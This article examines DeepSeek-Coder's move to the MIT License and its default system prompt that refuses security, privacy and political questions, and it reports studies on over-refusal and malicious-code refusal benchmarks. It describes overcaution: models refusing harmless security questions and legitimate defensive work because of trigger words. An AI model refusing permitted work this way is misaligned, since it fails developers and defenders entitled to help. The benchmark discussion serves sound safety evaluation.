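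The change to the MIT License removed all eleven restrictions from R1. According to a copy of DeepSeek's license file for R1, people may use the model "without restriction", so military use no longer breaches the license. Laws on harassment, discrimination and personal data still apply. Developers also no longer have to pass restrictions on to models trained on R1's output, and DeepSeek explicitly invited them to train such models.

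Three months after the announcement, Teplitskiy and colleagues still wrote that R1's weights had the custom license with its use restrictions, which contradicts DeepSeek's release note. DeepSeek had also announced that its open-source repositories would "uniformly" adopt the MIT License, which could be read as covering the older models. But in May 2025 DeepSeek's page for the v1.5 base model still had the old license label, so the safe assumption is that the restrictions still apply to the original DeepSeek-Coder.

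Later releases kept the MIT License. A participant in *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, noted that a new version of V3 had switched to it. Willison (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4* that the V4 preview models of April 2026 use the standard MIT text.

DeepSeek now plans to limit some risks by choosing which weights to release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a 12-page summary of the company's risk policy, published on 3 December 2026. DeepSeek will continue to release weights mainly under the MIT License, but each release will need separate approval from its online services. Before making a model downloadable, DeepSeek will compare it with the strongest open model then available and with leading closed ones.

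## The instruction to refuse non-coding questions, and the place of safety in the documents

DeepSeek's instruct models come with a default system prompt, text placed before the user's first message that sets out how the model should behave. It describes the model as "an AI programming assistant" that answers only "questions related to computer science" and is supposed to refuse "politically sensitive questions, security and privacy issues, and other non-computer science questions".

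DeepSeek printed the full text of the prompt in the README, below the sample code for chatting with the models. The prompt includes an instruction to refuse non-coding questions, so someone who asks for a soup recipe should get a refusal. In practice, that depends on whether the prompt reaches the model and whether the model follows it.

### How the prompt reaches the model

A chat model receives a conversation as one long string of text. The chat template, a short program in one of the model's configuration files, builds that string. khulnasoft, in *Update tokenizer_config.json*, copied DeepSeek's template to another model's page on Hugging Face. The template works in four steps:

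1. It searches the conversation for a system message, in which an application gives the model its own instructions.
2. If there is none, it inserts DeepSeek's default prompt.
3. It adds the messages in order, with headings that separate the user's instructions from the model's responses.
4. It ends with an empty response heading, and the model writes what comes next.

The prompt is therefore an application setting and does not show what the model learned in training. A developer who adds any system message, even "Answer in French", replaces the whole default prompt. But DeepSeek's sample code has no system message, only a user's request for a sorting program, so anyone who copies it gets the refusal instruction and may not notice.

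Ollama includes the same prompt in its packaged version of the 33B model, so people who run this version locally also get the prompt, even if they never open a configuration file.

At least one version of the template had a bug that made the default prompt hard to replace. In *It seems that this model sometimes ignores user instruction*, a Hugging Face discussion of another developer's model that used the template, a user reported that the model worked properly once they removed the default prompt. They suspected that the template always inserted it.

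The code in the post supports this suspicion. It is written in Jinja, a template language in which a variable changed inside a loop normally returns to its old value when the loop ends. The template searched for a system message inside a loop, lost the result, and inserted the default message even when the app had supplied its own. A travel app would have sent the model two conflicting instructions, one to help with travel and one to refuse anything outside computer science. The version that khulnasoft copied avoids the bug by keeping the result after the loop ends. The two copies do not show which version DeepSeek distributed, or for how long.

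It is also unclear when DeepSeek added the prompt. On 5 November, TheBloke (2023) proposed a one-line change to the 6.7B instruct model's configuration file in *Update tokenizer_config.json*. The proposal had no description, and DeepSeek accepted it the same day. The file therefore existed within days of the release, but the change may have been unrelated to the prompt.

### Security questions and harmful questions

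"Security and privacy issues" is an odd item on a coding assistant's list of refusals, because security is part of everyday programming. For example, a developer might ask how to store customers' passwords safely. The question is harmless, and a good answer protects people. Under the instruction, the model should answer it because it belongs to computer science, but also refuse it because it is a security issue.

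The word "other" in the prompt adds to the confusion, since it implies that security and privacy are not part of computer science. DeepSeek may have been thinking of national security and people's private lives. It may also have meant "safety", because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security. DeepSeek does not explain the item in the README, so these are guesses.

A model that refuses requests because they contain security vocabulary can fail the people who defend computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber defense contest. The three models tested refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The study did not measure the effect of DeepSeek's prompt, but it suggests that a broad reading of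 "security issues" could lead a model to refuse legitimate defensive work.

The rest of the prompt limits topics rather than harm. A soup recipe is harmless but off-topic, while a request for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is as much a computer science question as a request for a sorting function. The security item might lead the model to refuse the ransomware request, but it could equally lead it to refuse the question about passwords. The prompt has no rule against harm, which would depend on what someone could do with the answer, and the DeepSeek License doesn't explicitly ban malware either.

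A limit on topics can still be useful for a model that is weak outside its specialty. Guo and colleagues report that the 6.7B instruct model scored 37.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where random guessing would get about 25%. Its answers about medicine or history would often have been wrong.

China's rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, may explain the political item in the prompt. They date from August 2023, less than three months before the release. They require conformity with state ideology and bar politically sensitive content, according to Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. DeepSeek does not mention the rules in the README, so the link is only a plausible guess.

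Qiu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's later R1 model, through the company's online service, on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. The service gave no answer on 12 topics, and on another 72 the model's reasoning contained keywords from the question but its answer contained none. These omissions were harder to detect than DeepSeek-Coder's instruction, which anyone can read in the README.

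### Whether the models learned to refuse

Instruction tuning may also have taught the models to refuse. If the training data paired off-topic or harmful requests with refusals, a model could refuse such requests even without the prompt. Guo and colleagues do not report whether the data included such pairs.

A researcher could separate the two influences by asking an instruct model the same 100 off-topic questions with and without the default prompt. If the model refused 90 questions with the prompt and 5 without it, the prompt would account for nearly all the refusals. If it refused 90 and 85, most of the refusals would come from training. The same comparison would work for harmful requests.

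There is little published evidence on this. The Hugging Face discussion concerns another developer's model, and the user did not count refusals. The best available figures come from *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether 11 models, including the 7B v1.5 instruct model from January 2024, refuse to write malicious code.

The benchmark has 473 requests. The malicious purpose is explicit in 80 of them, such as a request for code to flood a network with traffic, and less direct in the others. The table gives the share of requests that each selected model refused.

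| Model | 80 explicit requests | All 473 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.75% | 48.84% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B v1.5 | 81.25% | 44.19% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 78.75% | 30.66% |
| GPT-4 | 75.00% | 35.73% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70.00% | 18.39% |
| Average of all 11 models | 60.80% | 28.71% |

DeepSeek-Coder did well by the standards of 2024, with the second-highest refusal rate overall and the third-highest on explicit requests. It refused 65 of the 80 explicit requests, slightly more than GPT-4's 60, and complied with the other 15. Three models that refused less than 9% of all requests pulled the overall average down. DeepSeek-Coder complied with more than half of the full set.

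The figures are approximate. Chen and colleagues collected only one answer per request, and the models chose their words with some randomness, so a second run would give somewhat different numbers. They used GPT-4 to classify the answers and checked 269 of its labels by hand. GPT-4 had identified all 60 refusals but had also counted 5 other answers as refusals, so the true refusal rates may be slightly lower.

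The benchmark does not show whether the refusals came from the prompt or from training. Chen and colleagues sent each model requests in its own chat format, using the built-in template where there was one, so DeepSeek's default prompt was probably in place. The model may have refused malicious code as a "security issue". Chen and colleagues did not report a run without the prompt.

The result may not carry over to the November 2023 models either, because v1.5 started from a general-purpose model and those models did not. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B refused more often than CodeLlama 13B, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. If specializing in code weakens refusals, the older DeepSeek models might have refused less than v1.5, but this is speculative because the study has no figures for the older models.

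Results from other benchmarks can't easily fill the gap. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 sets of malicious coding requests, each containing between 100 and 12,662 requests. It concludes that refusal rates from different sets are not comparable, because the sets differ in the kinds of malware they cover, the form of the requests and how researchers label the answers.

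Young and Moody also separate requests to explain malware from requests to write it. In their unpublished tests, 13 coding models almost always refused to explain harmful topics but refused less often to write the matching code, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A model that refuses to describe how a keylogger (a program that secretly records typing) works might still write one, so a few trial questions in a chat window are a poor guide to how a coding model handles malicious requests.

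### Safety in the technical report

Guo and colleagues wrote almost nothing about safety in the technical report. They come closest when they describe the instruction data as "helpful and impartial", but they define neither word. They do not mention the refusal instruction, and the report has no section on limitations.

The tests Guo and colleagues report measure only ability, not whether the models help with malicious requests. The model succeeds in all the sample conversations, where it writes a snake game, builds a student database and solves a contest problem.

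The documents also report no test of whether the models write insecure code in response to innocent requests. Young and Moody treat this separately from refusal, with its own benchmarks. It probably matters to more users, because someone who asks for a login page could get one that is easy to break into, and no refusal instruction would prevent that.

These omissions were arguably normal. The technical report is about how DeepSeek built the models and how well they program. Tests for malicious requests were also new. Young and Moody date the first of their 13 sets to mid-2023, and in 2024 Chen and colleagues still presented theirs as the first benchmark of its kind. And even the 33B instruct model failed most of the LeetCode contest problems, so it was unlikely to give a skilled attacker much help.

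But DeepSeek's closest competitors had paid some attention to safety. Chen and colleagues cite the 2023 CodeLlama paper as evidence that CodeLlama may be less safe than Llama 2 in certain respects, which suggests that Meta had compared the two. Guo and colleagues cite the same paper. BigCode's license for StarCoder banned using the model for malware. These examples show that developers of open code models were already considering misuse, though they don't prove that thorough safety testing was standard in 2023.

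The lack of established benchmarks also doesn't explain why Guo and colleagues left out the refusal instruction. DeepSeek wrote the rule and could have used a few hundred questions to check whether its models followed it, at almost no cost. Publishing the results would have shown developers how far they could rely on the default prompt and what would change if they replaced it. This information matters more for open weights than for an online service, because DeepSeek can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.
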